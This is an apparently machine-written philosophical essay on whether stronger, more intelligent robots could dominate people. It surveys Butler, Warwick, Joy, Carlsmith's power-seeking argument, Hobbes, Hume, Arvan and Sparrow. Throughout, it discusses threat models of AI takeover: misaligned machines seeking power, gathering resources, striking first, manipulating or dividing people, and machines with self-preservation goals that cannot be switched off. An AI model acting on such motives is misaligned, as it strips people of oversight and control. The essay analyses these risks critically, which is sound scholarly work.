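# Could stronger, faster and more intelligent robots gain the upper hand over people?

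## What it means for robots to have the upper hand

Some people fear that robots stronger, faster, tougher and more intelligent than human beings would end up in charge of them, whether at home, at work or across the world. Samuel Butler raised the idea in a New Zealand newspaper in 1863, before the word "robot" existed, and playwrights, computer scientists and philosophers have argued about it since. The argument is partly about how strong and clever machines will become. It is also about power, because the stronger or cleverer party to a relationship does not always get its way. Parents, for example, do not always get their way with small children.

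A household example can illustrate most of the basic terms. Suppose a woman in her eighties lives with a machine that carries her laundry and helps her out of the bath. The machine is a robot because, unlike a washing machine running a fixed cycle, it has a body, senses its surroundings and acts on them with some independence. If it has two arms and two legs, it is also a humanoid. It is autonomous if it finds its own way around the furniture, and remotely controlled if a technician across town steers it. The capability gap is the difference between what the machine can do and what she can do. There are several such gaps, since a machine may lift three times as much as she can without understanding why she is laughing. The humanoids that set running records in 2026 were ahead only in speed.

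Suppose a woman who relies on a robot at home wants to go out on an icy morning, and the robot stands in the doorway. The upper hand belongs to whichever party can usually get its way when interests conflict, so mornings when she would have stayed in anyway do not count. She may also stay in out of deference, letting the robot's judgement settle the matter because she assumes it knows more about ice than she does. Her dependence also gives the robot, or whoever controls it, power over her, and that power grows the more she relies on the robot to get out of the bath. The robot need not be a superintelligence for any of this to happen. *Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow, 2023) follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom in taking a superintelligence to be an intellect far beyond human thinking in nearly every field.

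### The argument

The fear can take the form of three premises and a conclusion:

1. Robots will exceed people in strength, speed, toughness and intelligence.
2. A party with that much superiority can get its way when interests conflict.
3. Nothing reliable will stop some robots, or the people who direct them, from doing so.

Therefore people could lose control of their relationship with robots.

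The conclusion is about what could happen, so it is much easier to defend than a forecast. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith covers similar ground at greater length in a better-known argument about AI in general. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) contains a summary of that argument. Carlsmith holds that by 2070 powerful, goal-directed AI systems will be feasible and people will have strong incentives to build them. He also holds that aligned systems, roughly those that try to do what their designers or users want, will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive. On his account, some misaligned systems will seek power over people, and the problem will grow until humanity has no power left, which would be a catastrophe. None of these steps involves bodies. Strength, speed and toughness are specific to the fear of robots, and it is a fair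 question how much they add.

### From Butler to Bill Joy

Butler's letter, *Darwin Among the Machines*, appeared in The Press of Christchurch on 13 June 1863 under the name Cellarius. Butler wrote that machines were improving far faster than animals or plants, and that people were giving them more power every day, along with a self-regulating capacity that would serve them as intellect had served humanity. Butler predicted that people would eventually be to machines what horses and dogs are to people, and expected them to live fairly comfortably. People mostly treat their animals well, and machines would do the same because they would need people to feed them, repair them and above all make more of them. It is hard to tell how far Butler was joking, since the letter also mentions courtship between steam engines. It ends by calling for every machine to be destroyed, and adds that if this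 is already impossible, human servitude has begun. According to Osborne's *In New Zealand, the young Samuel Butler suggests the Darwinian rise*, the letter later became a chapter of Butler's novel Erewhon (1872).

Karel Capek's play *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* (English version 1923) supplied the name "robot". In it, a factory turns out millions of artificial workers made of synthetic living matter rather than metal. One of them, Radius, tells the general manager's wife that people are not as strong or as skilful as the Robots, and that he wants to be master over people. The Robots' manifesto says that they are stronger and more intelligent than man, and calls him a parasite. Their victory also depends on other advantages. Governments had bought Robots as soldiers, and a company scientist has secretly changed the Robots' temperament so that they can hate. By the time of the revolt,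 they outnumber people by at least a thousand to one and hold the firearms, telegraphs, radio stations, railways and ships. The managers believe they still have an advantage because only they know how to make new Robots, but the general manager's wife has just burned the formula.

A famous remark about machines gaining the upper hand appears in *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), a Life magazine feature about a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Marvin Minsky of MIT, a founder of artificial intelligence, told Darrach that people might never get control back once computers had it: "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." Minsky also expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average person within three to eight years, a prediction that was wrong by decades.

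The joke reflected an argument that people could become too dependent on computers to turn them off, even if the machines had no malice and no arms or legs. AI experts told Darrach that governments would gradually hand economic planning to computers, and Darrach thought military planning might follow, to save time and money. Minsky said that unplugging a system that defends a country or runs its economy would be like cutting off the country's food supply, and would leave the United States at the mercy of the Soviet Union.

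Kevin Warwick, professor of cybernetics at Reading University, predicted that robots would gain the upper hand. *Come in humans, your time is up* (1997), a newspaper article published the day after his book *March of the Machines* came out that March, summarizes his reasoning. Warwick argues that many animals are stronger or faster than people, yet people dominate them, so human dominance must rest on intelligence. Machines are becoming more intelligent all the time, and they have advantages that brains lack, such as a network's ability to spread its decision-making over a wide area.

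An intelligent network with no physical means of acting could at most take over banking and share dealing. Armies give such systems physical power. Once a state lets an intelligent system launch missiles or pilotless aircraft by itself, the system may decide to fire before the enemy does. If the enemy has such a system too, the more intelligent one wins and people are pawns. By then, neither side can switch its system off without leaving itself open to attack. The internet can't be switched off either, because it is too big and people depend on it too much. *In the Mind of the Machine* (Andrew, 1999), a review of the revised edition of Warwick's book, adds a step that the article skips: the threat comes from machines that have acquired a goal of self-preservation, by design or by evolution, and autonomous weapons are among the likeliest to have one. Warwick's scenario ends in slavery, with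 people farmed and perhaps kept as pets.

Warwick concedes more here than he seems to notice. If strength and speed did not put people above the animals, it is unclear why they should put robots above people, and most of premise 1 then does not support his conclusion. Andrew also found that for much of the book Warwick equates intelligence with the power to dominate, which makes "the more intelligent party dominates" true by definition. That leaves open whether a machine that excels at chess or share dealing is intelligent in that sense.

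Three years later Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought the fear to a wide audience in *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000). He quotes a passage that had impressed him before he learned that Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, wrote it. The passage imagines machines that do everything better than people and considers two outcomes. People may leave more decisions to the machines each year, because the machines decide better, until turning them off would amount to suicide. Or people may keep control, in which case a tiny elite controls the large systems and no longer needs anyone else's labour.

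Joy also quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who compared robots to the North American mammals that displaced South America's marsupials. Moravec thought that in a completely free market, robotic industries would bid up the price of matter, energy and space until people could not afford to live, though taxes on the robots' output might support people for a long while. Joy himself stresses that robots could copy themselves, whereas a bomb goes off only once. In Butler's comfortable version, machines stay kind because they cannot reproduce without human help, and robots that copy themselves would not have that reason.

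### Which premise each side disputes

Most people who doubt premise 1, the capability gap, do not expect machines to become intelligent in the relevant sense. Sparrow reported in 2023 that many computer scientists thought the whole discussion silly for that reason. Advances in AI since then have made that view much harder to defend, though skill at reasoning does not by itself make a machine dexterous.

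In *The supposed inevitability of robot domination*, Whitby (2000) mainly argues against Premise 2, that superiority brings the upper hand. Whitby grants that a tyranny of machines is possible but denies that it is inevitable. The most intelligent people have never ruled human societies, so Warwick cannot simply infer power from intelligence. This is a good reply to Warwick's certainty but a weaker one to the premise itself, because differences in intelligence between politicians are small compared with the gap Warwick imagines. Warwick's own comparison, between people and animals, has a gap of the right size, but animals did not design the people who rule them.

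Andrew's objection to premise 2 seems to me the more useful one, because it changes who is on each side. A breakaway group of machines would face people working together with all the machines that had stayed loyal, so the contest looks less one-sided. How much that helps depends on whether the loyal machines are as capable as the rebels and whether they stay loyal.

Premise 3, that nothing reliable stands in the way, is the most criticized. Whitby and Thorstad deny that more capable machines would necessarily want power. But Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that a misaligned machine more capable than humanity would probably have strong reasons to take control, though they concede that the case, while credible, is not yet established. Sparrow thinks the premise is unnecessary, since a machine that *could* interfere with people at will would already dominate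 them.

### A flat, a workplace and the world

People who argue about this often switch between three different relationships. One is between a single person and a single robot, such as a woman and the robot in her flat, where physical strength matters. If the robot blocks a doorway and she cannot push past it, it has the upper hand at that moment. But she also has a telephone, a daughter, neighbours and the law, and the robot may be back in the shop within days.

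In a workplace or an institution, whoever sets the schedule, approves the loan or decides who gets hired has the upper hand, and physical force matters little. A machine can gain that position because people find its decisions convenient and stop checking them. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) measures human power as a person's ability to attain a wide range of possible goals, whatever they happen to want. By that measure, warehouse workers lose power if they could achieve less after some years of automated scheduling than they could before, even if nobody ever overruled them.

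For humanity as a whole, the issue is whether people can still collectively decide their own future. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung count the loss of that control, the disenfranchisement of everyone, or extinction as a takeover catastrophe. At this scale, weapons, factories, networks and numbers matter, but a single robot's grip strength does not. Warwick, Minsky and Joy were writing about this scale, while Radius's taunt about strength applies to the smaller scale of the flat.

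Evidence from one scale is a poor guide to another. For generations, forklifts have lifted more than any warehouse worker could, but this has given them no authority in the warehouse. Minsky's computers could have taken over a country without physically overpowering anyone.

### Ability, motive and ownership

The robot in the flat may be able to keep the woman indoors but never do it. Whitby suspects that writers who overlook this possibility are projecting human motives onto machines. Gaining power over people would take a great deal of effort, and Whitby sees no reason why robots would try unless somebody had built in the motive.

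The usual view is that a machine could seek power as a means to some other goal, without wanting it for its own sake. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes power-seeking as a tendency to keep options open and gather resources, whatever the goal, and explicitly distinguishes it from a wish to dominate humans. It gives the example of an experiment in which AI agents playing hide-and-seek learned to take control of the objects around them, even though they scored points only for hiding and finding. Similarly, a household robot whose only goal was to prevent falls would have a reason to keep the front-door key, since it could then stop people from going out and falling.

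Thorstad accepts that power is useful for many goals but denies that this settles what a machine will do. Money would also be useful for many things, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even if sure of getting away with it, because other people's welfare and the rule of law matter too. Defenders of premise 3 therefore have to show that some machines would care so little about such things that they would accept disempowering humanity to achieve their goals. The hide-and-seek agents do not show this, because they had nothing else to care about.

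If the robot blocks the door because the daughter told it to, her mother has lost the upper hand to her, and the robot is only the means. Whitby treats human malevolence as a familiar problem, quite distinct from a robot takeover. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think that the two are hard to separate in practice, because reducing one danger can increase the other. A would-be dictator cannot rely on a machine that pursues its own ends to carry out a plan, so making machines faithfully do what their owners want also makes them more useful to him. They consider both dangers especially pronounced when the machine is a robot.

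Obedience therefore addresses only half of premise 3. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) is concerned about states as owners. It predicts that governments seeking international influence will drive the development of the most powerful AIs, and that governments that don't put power first will lose ground to those that do. Engineers might be able to fix a robot that takes control for itself, but an owner who takes control through obedient robots is a problem for courts, voters and rival states. Those checks work while the other parties still have some power of their own, a condition that Hobbes and Hume also considered.

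## The case that justice needs rough equality of power

Most people leave their neighbours' property alone. One old explanation is that neighbours are roughly equal in power, so anyone who steals can expect retaliation. If this is the main reason people treat each other justly, machines far more powerful than people would not have that reason to treat us justly. That would support premise 3, that nothing reliable stands in the machines' way.

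### Hobbes and shared vulnerability

Hobbes (1651), in *Of the Natural Condition of Mankind*, the thirteenth chapter of *Leviathan*, admits that some people are plainly stronger or quicker than others. He thinks this matters little, because "the weakest has strength enough to kill the strongest", either by a secret plot or by joining with others who face the same danger. Setting aside science, which few people have, he finds people's minds even more equal than their bodies, because practical wisdom comes from experience, and everyone gains about the same amount in equal time. He adds, half-jokingly, that nearly everyone is content with his own share of wisdom, which is usually a sign that a thing is evenly distributed.

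Hobbes argues that equality first leads people to fight, because two people who want the same thing each have a reasonable hope of getting it. A man who plants and builds can expect others to band together and take his land, and perhaps his life, and whoever takes it is then in the same danger. The sensible precaution is to strike first and keep mastering others until nobody is left who could be a threat. Without a common power to fear, people live in a state of war, by which Hobbes means a standing readiness to fight. Farming and trade are then hardly worth the trouble, and nothing counts as unjust, because there is no law.

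Equality leads to peace only indirectly. Nobody can permanently win a contest between equals, so everyone keeps fearing death and wanting the comforts that safe work would bring. Those motives incline people to peace, and by reasoning they can find terms that they could all accept. Even the strongest man has reason to accept them, because he is vulnerable when he sleeps.

A robot doesn't sleep, and if a copy of its software exists elsewhere, destroying its body may do it very little harm. Machines can also pool what thousands of them have learned, so equal time would not give people and machines equal experience. The greatest worry concerns Hobbes's advice to strike first. People eventually prefer rules because none of them can remove every threat by attacking, and a party that could would not have that reason to stop.

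### Hume's weaker creatures

David Hume explicitly made equality a condition of justice. In *An Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), he argues that rules of justice exist because they are useful and lapse wherever they stop being useful. He tests this with extreme cases. If everything were as plentiful as air, nobody would bother with property. If everyone cared about others as much as about themselves, nobody would need to bind anyone with a promise. After a shipwreck, people may seize whatever will save them, whoever owns it.

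Hume then imagines a species of rational creatures living among us, so weak in body and mind that they could never resist us or retaliate, however badly we treated them. He thinks humanity would require us to treat them gently, but justice would not restrain us, and they could have no rights or property against us. They would keep their belongings only for as long as we let them. Hume calls this relationship "absolute command on the one side, and servile obedience on the other", rather than a society, which supposes some equality. His reason is again usefulness. Mistreating these creatures would never cause us any inconvenience, so rules against it would be useless to us.

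*Hume on Resentment* (Baier, 1980) notes that Hume's earlier *Treatise* listed only moderate scarcity and moderate selfishness as conditions of justice. The *Enquiry* adds that the parties must be able to make each other feel the effects of their resentment. This kind of equality requires much less than equal strength, since a weaker party can meet the condition if it can still hurt the stronger one.

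Baier also objects that the powerless can have rights in principle, since children have rights under laws that adults make. She suggests that the most charitable reading of Hume is that the weak cannot *depend* on the strong to include them. This weaker claim is more plausible than the original and is enough to support the fear of robots.

Hume gives real examples. He thinks animals are plainly in this position, though he leaves it to others to decide how far they possess reason. Colonised peoples are a more awkward case. He writes that Europeans' great superiority over American Indians tempted the Europeans to imagine that they stood in the same relation to Indians as to animals, and that they threw off all restraints of justice and even of humanity.

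This example weakens Hume's own account. It suggests that the stronger party can act as if it were invincible even when it is not. It also shows the sentiment of humanity, which was supposed to protect those whom justice does not cover, failing along with justice. Zagorac (2015), in *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable*, argues that this weakness is general. People can feel for any suffering creature, but in practice they act mostly for those close to them.

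### People as the weaker species

According to Zagorac, the political philosopher Brian Barry commented in 1989 that human beings could themselves be Hume's weaker creatures if they met a species with much more advanced technology. If robots were that species, people would keep their houses and savings only while the robots allowed it. If the robot in the old woman's flat took her front-door key, she could call this unkind, but it would mean nothing to say that the key was hers. Her only protection would be the robot's compassion, if it had any.

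Barry adds that on Hume's view justice would lapse among human beings too. That seems to go too far, because villagers whose conqueror could take their land at any time still need rules about who owns which goat.

The reversal has limits, because Hume's creatures are incapable of *all* resistance. People who can still cut the power, withhold spare parts or sabotage a factory can make their resentment felt, and as long as they can, rules that keep the peace are of some use to both sides. Hume therefore describes what would happen if the gap in capability grew until the weaker side could not resist at all, but he doesn't say how wide that gap must be.

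He also gives the stronger party a reason for restraint other than fear. He says rules of justice begin within families, then spread to whole societies and later between societies, as people find it useful to deal with one another. Robots that gained from dealing with people might keep to rules for the same reason, though whether they would gain more by trading or by seizing what people have is a question for economic models of conflict.

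### Rawls's conditions

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the American philosopher John Rawls adopted Hume's conditions and called them the "circumstances of justice", which make human cooperation both possible and necessary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* follows Rawls in dividing them into objective and subjective circumstances. The objective circumstances are that people have roughly similar powers of body and mind, that others could together overpower any one of them, and that goods are moderately scarce. The subjective ones are that people have their own plans and attachments, and that their knowledge and judgement are limited. Rawls later put more emphasis on these limits, because they mean that even fair-minded people will disagree.

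Robots and people could meet most of these conditions. They would compete for electricity, metal and land, their aims could differ, and machines make mistakes too. The condition they might not meet is rough similarity of power. Rawls requires only that people's capacities be comparable enough that none of them can dominate the rest. A robot that can carry a piano upstairs does not violate this condition, but a group of robots too powerful for any alliance to restrain would.

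If the condition fails, the consequences are smaller for Rawls's theory than for Hume's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rawls believes in human rights and in some natural duties that hold outside any shared society. He also thinks that people normally have a sense of justice, which leads them to do what is just for its own sake. On this view, a powerful party that robbed a helpless one could still be doing wrong. But Rawls can assume a sense of justice because he is writing about human beings, who could hardly live together without one, whereas a machine might not have one.

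### Arvan's New Control Problem

The fullest application of these conditions to machines comes from Arvan (2022), in *Varieties of Artificial Moral Agency and the New Control Problem*. Arvan first asks what kind of moral machine would be safe to build. A machine that applies moral rules without understanding them as people do might enslave humanity to protect it from war. A machine with human faults such as selfishness edited out might become a zealot, ready to sacrifice millions of people for a good cause. It is therefore tempting to build machines that understand morality in broadly the way that people do. Arvan's argument about these human-like machines runs as follows:

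1. They would share human weaknesses, including selfishness and weakness of will.
2. They would probably have far greater powers than any human being.
3. They would probably be persons, intelligent and conscious with interests of their own, and so have a claim to rights like ours.
4. If people left them unrestrained, they would be tempted to abuse their advantages, for example by taking over governments or exterminating people who got in their way.
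5. If people restrained them with kill switches or built-in limits on their motives, people could harm them without risking harm in return, and would be tempted to do so.
6. To avoid both outcomes, neither group must be able to dominate the other, and nobody yet knows how to ensure that.

The older control problem was how people could control machines, while Arvan's New Control Problem is how to stop people and machines from wrongly controlling each other. Step 5 makes this problem new. People might even program the machines never to object to their treatment, which would enslave them in thought as well as action.

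Arvan supports step 6 by arguing that revolutions or foreign armies tend to overthrow human tyrants in the end because no tyrant is vastly superior in mind or body to everyone else. A party that was vastly superior could rule for ever. It would also have a motive to, since giving up some control might allow the other side to dominate it. This is Hobbes's reasoning about striking first, except that the winner could now keep its power.

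Arvan considers four ways to restore the balance of power. Implants could make people and machines treat each other fairly, but many people would refuse them, and correcting moral faults may create new ones. Developers could cap the machines' intelligence or confine them, but if the machines are persons, this means deciding how capable another person may be. People could enhance their abilities to keep up, but this would probably start an arms race. Authorities could put the machines under mass surveillance, but this is hard to justify if the machines have rights like ours. Arvan leaves open whether any solution exists.

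One half of the dilemma can be a problem without the other. If a laundry robot has no experiences and no interests, switching it off wrongs nobody, and step 5 is no longer a problem. Step 4 could still be one, because it requires only that the machine have great power and a motive to use it against people, and a machine without any inner life might have both. Arvan derives the motive from human psychology, so this version of the argument does not apply to machines without a human-like psychology. People who build those machines, however, face the risks that led Arvan to consider human-like ones.

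Arvan's evidence for step 2 was IBM's quiz-playing system Watson and strong chess engines, neither of which could do much else. AI has become far more general since 2022, so the step's claim about intelligence now has better support.

A more serious problem with the remedy is that Hobbes thought equals fight unless a common power restrains them. If people and machines were evenly matched and each feared that the other was about to pull ahead, each would have a good reason to strike first. Arvan accepts that rough equality is necessary but not sufficient for justice. Hobbes would add an authority over both sides, but it is hard to see who could hold that position without coming to dominate both.

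Arvan's remark about tyrants also applies to machines that are not persons and want nothing. A dictator needs soldiers, who can change sides. Obedient robots would remove that risk, and the rough equality that Hobbes found among human beings could disappear.

### Alliances, and the women in Hume's example

Hobbes's weak man usually needs allies to win, so the useful comparison is between groups. A robot that could overpower anyone in town is no more above the law than a heavyweight boxer, because the town can act together. This reply seems right at the scale of a home or workplace. It also allows for some machines to be on the human side, as Andrew pointed out in reviewing Warwick's book.

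Hobbes describes a kind of balance that holds without a common power. Kings watch each other like gladiators, with forts, guns and spies, while their subjects get on with their work. Relations between people and machines might settle into something similar, with daily life staying fairly ordinary despite tension at the top.

But machines can form alliances too. Copies of one program might find it easier to act together than people, who often disagree. Counting allies therefore helps people most if conflicts do not set all the machines against all the people. If they did, the capability gap would reappear between the two alliances.

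Hume's remarks about women suggest how a stronger alliance can fail to keep a weaker group down. In many nations, he writes, men have reduced women to something like slavery, and men acting together have always had the bodily force to keep them there. Yet he says women have commonly been able to "break the confederacy" and share in the rights of society, through their charm and skill in dealing with people. This overstates the rights of women in eighteenth-century Britain, where a wife's money and goods generally passed to her husband. Baier thinks the case of women led Hume to add equality to his conditions for justice. Hume's Treatise had described the special duties of chastity that society imposed on women, and it was natural to ask next whether women had any part in making those rules.

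The example suggests that greater strength isn't always enough to gain the upper hand. Men could use their strength to keep women down only while men cooperated with each other, and they wanted the goodwill of their wives and daughters. People might likewise keep some influence over robots that needed their cooperation, or over the companies that made the robots. But women were no less intelligent than men, whereas Hume's imaginary creatures are weaker than people in mind as well as body. Arvan expects advanced machines to be extremely good at predicting and manipulating human behaviour. If so, the machines could divide people more easily than people could divide the machines.

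### Equality as a rule for keeping the peace

So far, equality has been a fact about who could hurt whom. Risse (2020), in *Dangerous Science*, describes another reading of Hobbes, in which people are not in fact equal but have good reason to treat each other as if they were. The evidence comes from the Elements of Law, where Hobbes makes it a law of nature that people acknowledge each other as equals for the sake of peace, and he calls breaking that law pride. If people argued openly about who was superior and what the superior ones deserved, the conflict would never end.

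On this reading, equal standing does not depend on equal strength or intelligence, so a gap in either would not by itself end anyone's standing. Human beings differ widely in both and still have a reason to acknowledge each other as equals. People and robots could adopt the same rule of acknowledging each other as equals.

But the reason to adopt this norm of equality is that the alternative is endless conflict. If one side could win quickly and for good, it would lose that reason for modesty. The norm can therefore survive a fairly large gap in power, such as those between human beings, but only while the weaker party can still make trouble. Establishing the norm early, while machines or their owners still need people to accept it, would also help, although the habit of equality might not last once the reason for it is gone.

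Risse's *Moral Status and Political Membership* (2023) takes up the more extreme case, a rapid rise of superintelligent machines, and asks what moral status they might acknowledge in human beings. Risse thinks philosophy is dramatically unprepared for this question. Risse also raises the possibility of a political order based on public reason, in which people and superintelligences would justify shared rules to each other on terms that both could accept. This would give the machines a better reason than fear to respect people, but it assumes that they would care about justifying themselves to people, which is much of what is in dispute.

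### Justice for people who cannot strike back

Martha Nussbaum rejects the condition of equal power altogether. *Beyond the Social Contract* (2003) begins with people it leaves out. One is Sesha Kittay, a woman in her late twenties who loves music and pretty dresses and hugs her parents, but will never walk, talk or read. She cannot make anyone feel the effects of her resentment. If Hume is right, taking her belongings would be inhumane but not unjust, which is very hard to believe.

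The philosopher David Gauthier, who tries to derive morality from self-interested bargaining, accepts that people with unusual disabilities fall outside the moral relationships a bargain can create. Rawls postpones their claims until after the basic institutions are in place. Nussbaum thinks that both positions follow from treating society as a deal for mutual advantage between rough equals, since people making such a deal have no reason to include anyone who would use more resources than they contribute. Taylor (2014), in *The Circumstances of Justice*, rejects the accounts of Hobbes, Hume and Rawls on the same grounds, that their conditions for justice exclude too many people.

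Later in the same lecture, in The Tanner Lectures on Human Values, Nussbaum proposes an alternative in which a claim to justice rests on the dignity of a needy human being, regardless of what that person can offer or threaten. In her account, people cooperate out of love, compassion and attachment to justice, as well as for advantage. Very unequal relationships, such as those between carers and the people they care for, can still involve reciprocity.

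Nussbaum supports this with legal history. In 1892 the highest court of Massachusetts let the Cambridge public schools exclude John Watson, a boy with an intellectual disability, because his appearance and behaviour disturbed the other children. In 1972 a federal court in Washington, D.C., ruled that the city had to provide suitable schooling for children with mental disabilities, and that a shortage of funds must not fall more heavily on them than on others. Congress turned that ruling into national law in 1975. The stronger party had given the weaker one enforceable rights at considerable expense, though the children themselves posed no threat.

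This is the best evidence against the claim that justice between very unequal parties is impossible, but it also shows how insecure such justice can be. Eighty years passed between the two rulings. The children could not sue or vote, so even here the weak relied on allies who could. The people who made the new law had all once been helpless infants, and many could expect to need care again in old age. Nussbaum thinks this shared dependence is central to human sociability, but a robot starts work fully grown and never goes through a helpless infancy.

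Nussbaum therefore answers Hume on what the strong owe the weak. Machines that robbed people would wrong them, however helpless people had become. Her reply doesn't settle whether the machines would care about wronging anyone, which depends on how people build them and on whether engineers can give them an attachment to justice. Even if engineers can, Sparrow would object that people would still have masters and would be safe only because those masters were kind.

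## The case that even kind superior machines would dominate us

Suppose engineers manage to give very powerful machines a lasting concern for human welfare. The machines would then have the kindness that Hume thought would be the only check on a party nobody could resist. The philosopher Robert Sparrow thinks the result would still be a disaster, because people would lose their freedom even if the machines never harmed anyone. His argument depends on an account of freedom that the political philosopher Philip Pettit developed from the ideas of the Roman republic.

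### Freedom and the kindly boss

A clerk's boss can dismiss her whenever he likes, without giving a reason, but he is kind and lets her campaign for a party he detests. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, uses a similar case to argue that she isn't free to campaign, though most people would say she is because nobody is stopping her. He argues that she can speak only because her boss is willing to let her, so her boss is ultimately in charge. In an interview with Persuasion, Pettit said that for the Romans, having a boss made a person unfree, and that their standard example was a slave with a gentle master.

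Sparrow relies on three conditions from Pettit's 1997 book *Republicanism*. One party dominates another to the extent that (1) it can interfere with the other, (2) it can do so arbitrarily, and (3) the interference would affect choices that the other could otherwise make. Interfering can mean removing an option, attaching a penalty to it or lying about it. A boss can dominate employees without ever doing any of these things, because the first condition requires only the capacity. The choices that matter most are basic liberties such as speech, religion, movement and changing jobs, so someone doesn't dominate their colleagues just by being able to take the last biscuit.

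In the 1997 book, interference is arbitrary if the stronger party can choose it at will and nothing forces that choice to follow the other person's interests, as that person sees them. In later work Pettit more often describes such power as unchecked, or as outside the control of the person subject to it. The boss's power is therefore arbitrary even if he would never use it unfairly or capriciously. A tax office interferes with nearly everyone, but it need not dominate them if taxpayers share control over the tax laws.

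The clerk would gain that kind of control if she could contest her dismissal. If a tribunal could reinstate her, or a union could call a strike, her boss could still dismiss her for theft, but he would have to convince somebody who could overrule him. Pettit wants citizens to have similar control over the state, through elections, independent courts and protest. Some decisions will still go against people. If the government decides to build a prison behind someone's house, that person should have good reason to think it was tough luck, and that the decision would have been the same if no official had been hostile to them.

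Pettit uses the "eyeball test" to judge how much protection is enough. People pass it if they can look one another in the eye without good reason to fear or defer to anyone because of that person's power to interfere. The test depends on whether they have such a reason, not on how they feel. A shy person who looks away from an equal can still pass. A defiant clerk who outstares her boss still has reason to fear him if he can dismiss her. People can pass the test despite other inequalities, such as one owning a private plane while another takes the bus.

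*Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* (Pettit, 2024) defends this account by comparing it with two others. Hobbes thought people were unfree only when something prevented them from doing what they wanted. Isaiah Berlin objected that a prisoner could then become free by learning to enjoy prison. He concluded that freedom requires every door to be open, including doors a person doesn't want to use. Pettit adds that there must be no doorkeeper who can close them at will. This seems a natural extension of Berlin's point, since a clerk who becomes free by keeping her boss in a good mood is not much better off than a prisoner who becomes free by liking the cell.

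Some philosophers think the doorkeeper matters only because he might close the door. Goldwater reports that Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer accept that the slave's unfreedom then depends on how likely the master is to interfere. On that view, a master who was certain to stay kind would take away very little freedom. Pettit replies that living under someone's power is a separate worry from the chance of interference, and that it remains however small that chance becomes. He also says that a master who merely might appear one day does not dominate anyone yet. On this account, a superintelligence that nobody has built is only a risk to freedom.

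### Sparrow's argument

Sparrow starts from Minsky's remark that people would be lucky if computers kept them as pets, and asks what would be wrong with being a lucky pet. Many of those who worry about superintelligence work on what they call the Friendly AI problem, which is how to ensure that such a machine stays well disposed towards people. Sparrow supposes that they solve it. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, sets out Sparrow's argument in numbered steps, which come to this:

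1. People should want to be free.
2. If so, they should not want anything to exist that can interfere arbitrarily in their choices.
3. A friendly superintelligence could interfere arbitrarily in their choices.
4. So people should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.

Most of the dispute is about step 3, and Sparrow considers three objections to it.

One objection is that a friendly machine would interfere only when this was good for people. Sparrow answers that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator. Freedom has to be resilient, meaning it must not disappear as soon as a more powerful party decides that it should. The machine might well know better than people what is good for them, but they would still have no control over how it used that knowledge.

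Another objection is that the machine could ask people what they want and then carry it out, much as a civil service carries out the decisions of a parliament. Sparrow partly accepts this, and agrees that people can use AI as a tool for their own ends. But he holds that power is compatible with liberty only when it is "hostage to reason", meaning that rulers must justify what they do and lose the power to do it if the public remains unconvinced. Citizens can, as a last resort, overthrow a government, but writers on superintelligence generally assume that it could defeat any attempt to restrain it. It would therefore consult people only for as long as it chose to, and being consulted on those terms would not make them free in Sparrow's sense.

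The third and hardest objection is that engineers might build a machine that would never want to harm people. Sparrow replies that the machine could still harm them if it wanted to, so they would remain subject to its will. He admits that this case pushes republican intuitions about liberty to their limits. People would be free only if the machine were *unable* to act against their interests, presumably because its design prevented it from ever wanting to. Sparrow doubts that engineers could impose such limits on a superintelligence. If they could, they might permanently build in a mistaken idea of human interests. He also wonders whether a machine with such limits would be a real agent.

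That last doubt helps Sparrow's opponents more than it helps him. In Pettit's theory only an agent can dominate, so a machine that was not an agent could not dominate anyone. The people who set its limits might dominate us instead, but that is a different argument. The third objection also removes much of what makes the kindly boss worrying, which is that his mood could change. Pettit would still object to the machine's power. Someone who sides with Carter and Kramer would see hardly anything left to object to, and Sparrow's argument gives them little reason to change their minds.

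The case is much stronger against machines people might actually build, since nobody could be certain their kindness would last. Sparrow applies the eyeball test to such a machine and expects people to fail it. They would have a reason to pander to the machine, as dogs do to their owners, and find it hard to make plans while worrying about how it might react. Sparrow adds that many women and employees already know what it is like to keep a more powerful person happy.

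Sparrow concludes that work on making AI friendly is a distraction. He argues that if AI research might lead to a superintelligence, concern for freedom is a strong reason to halt the research that could produce one, and to reconsider whether to pursue AI at all. He has no settled view on how likely superintelligence is. He allows that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become an AI's pets, but says they should see this prospect as a threat rather than a promise.

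### Luck's reply: the same argument applied to God

Luck uses air travel to explain why the best case matters so much. People board planes although a crash would kill everyone, because the usual outcome is a safe arrival. If the best they could hope for was a hijacking that ended safely after a few traumatic days, they would refuse to board, whatever the odds. Sparrow's argument suggests that friendly AI is like that second kind of flight. Not everyone agrees, and Luck quotes Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, who said in 2015 that people would want to be the family pet and be taken care of all the time.

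Luck then replaces the superintelligence in the argument with God. If people should not want anything to exist that can interfere arbitrarily in their choices, and God could do so, they should not want God to exist. Luck borrows a fairly minimal idea of God from the philosopher Richard Swinburne, in which God is all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free, and therefore perfectly good. This God may never intervene in the world but could. Anyone who would like such a God to exist, whether or not they believe one does, must give up that wish, find a relevant difference between God and the machine, or reject one of Sparrow's steps.

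Luck looks for a difference in each of Sparrow's reasons and finds none:

- **Goodness.** God would interfere only for good reasons, but so would a friendly machine. People would have no more control over God's idea of their interests than over the machine's.
- **Consultation.** God might consider people's wishes before sending a flood, but they could not remove God from power afterwards.
- **Limits on desire.** A perfectly good God cannot want to do evil, and most people who think about such a God still regard God as an agent. Luck adds that an ordinary person may be unable to want to torture a child for fun and is no less an agent for that. A machine that could not want to be unfriendly might therefore be an agent too.
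- **The eyeball test.** People are even further from being God's equals than they would be from being a machine's.

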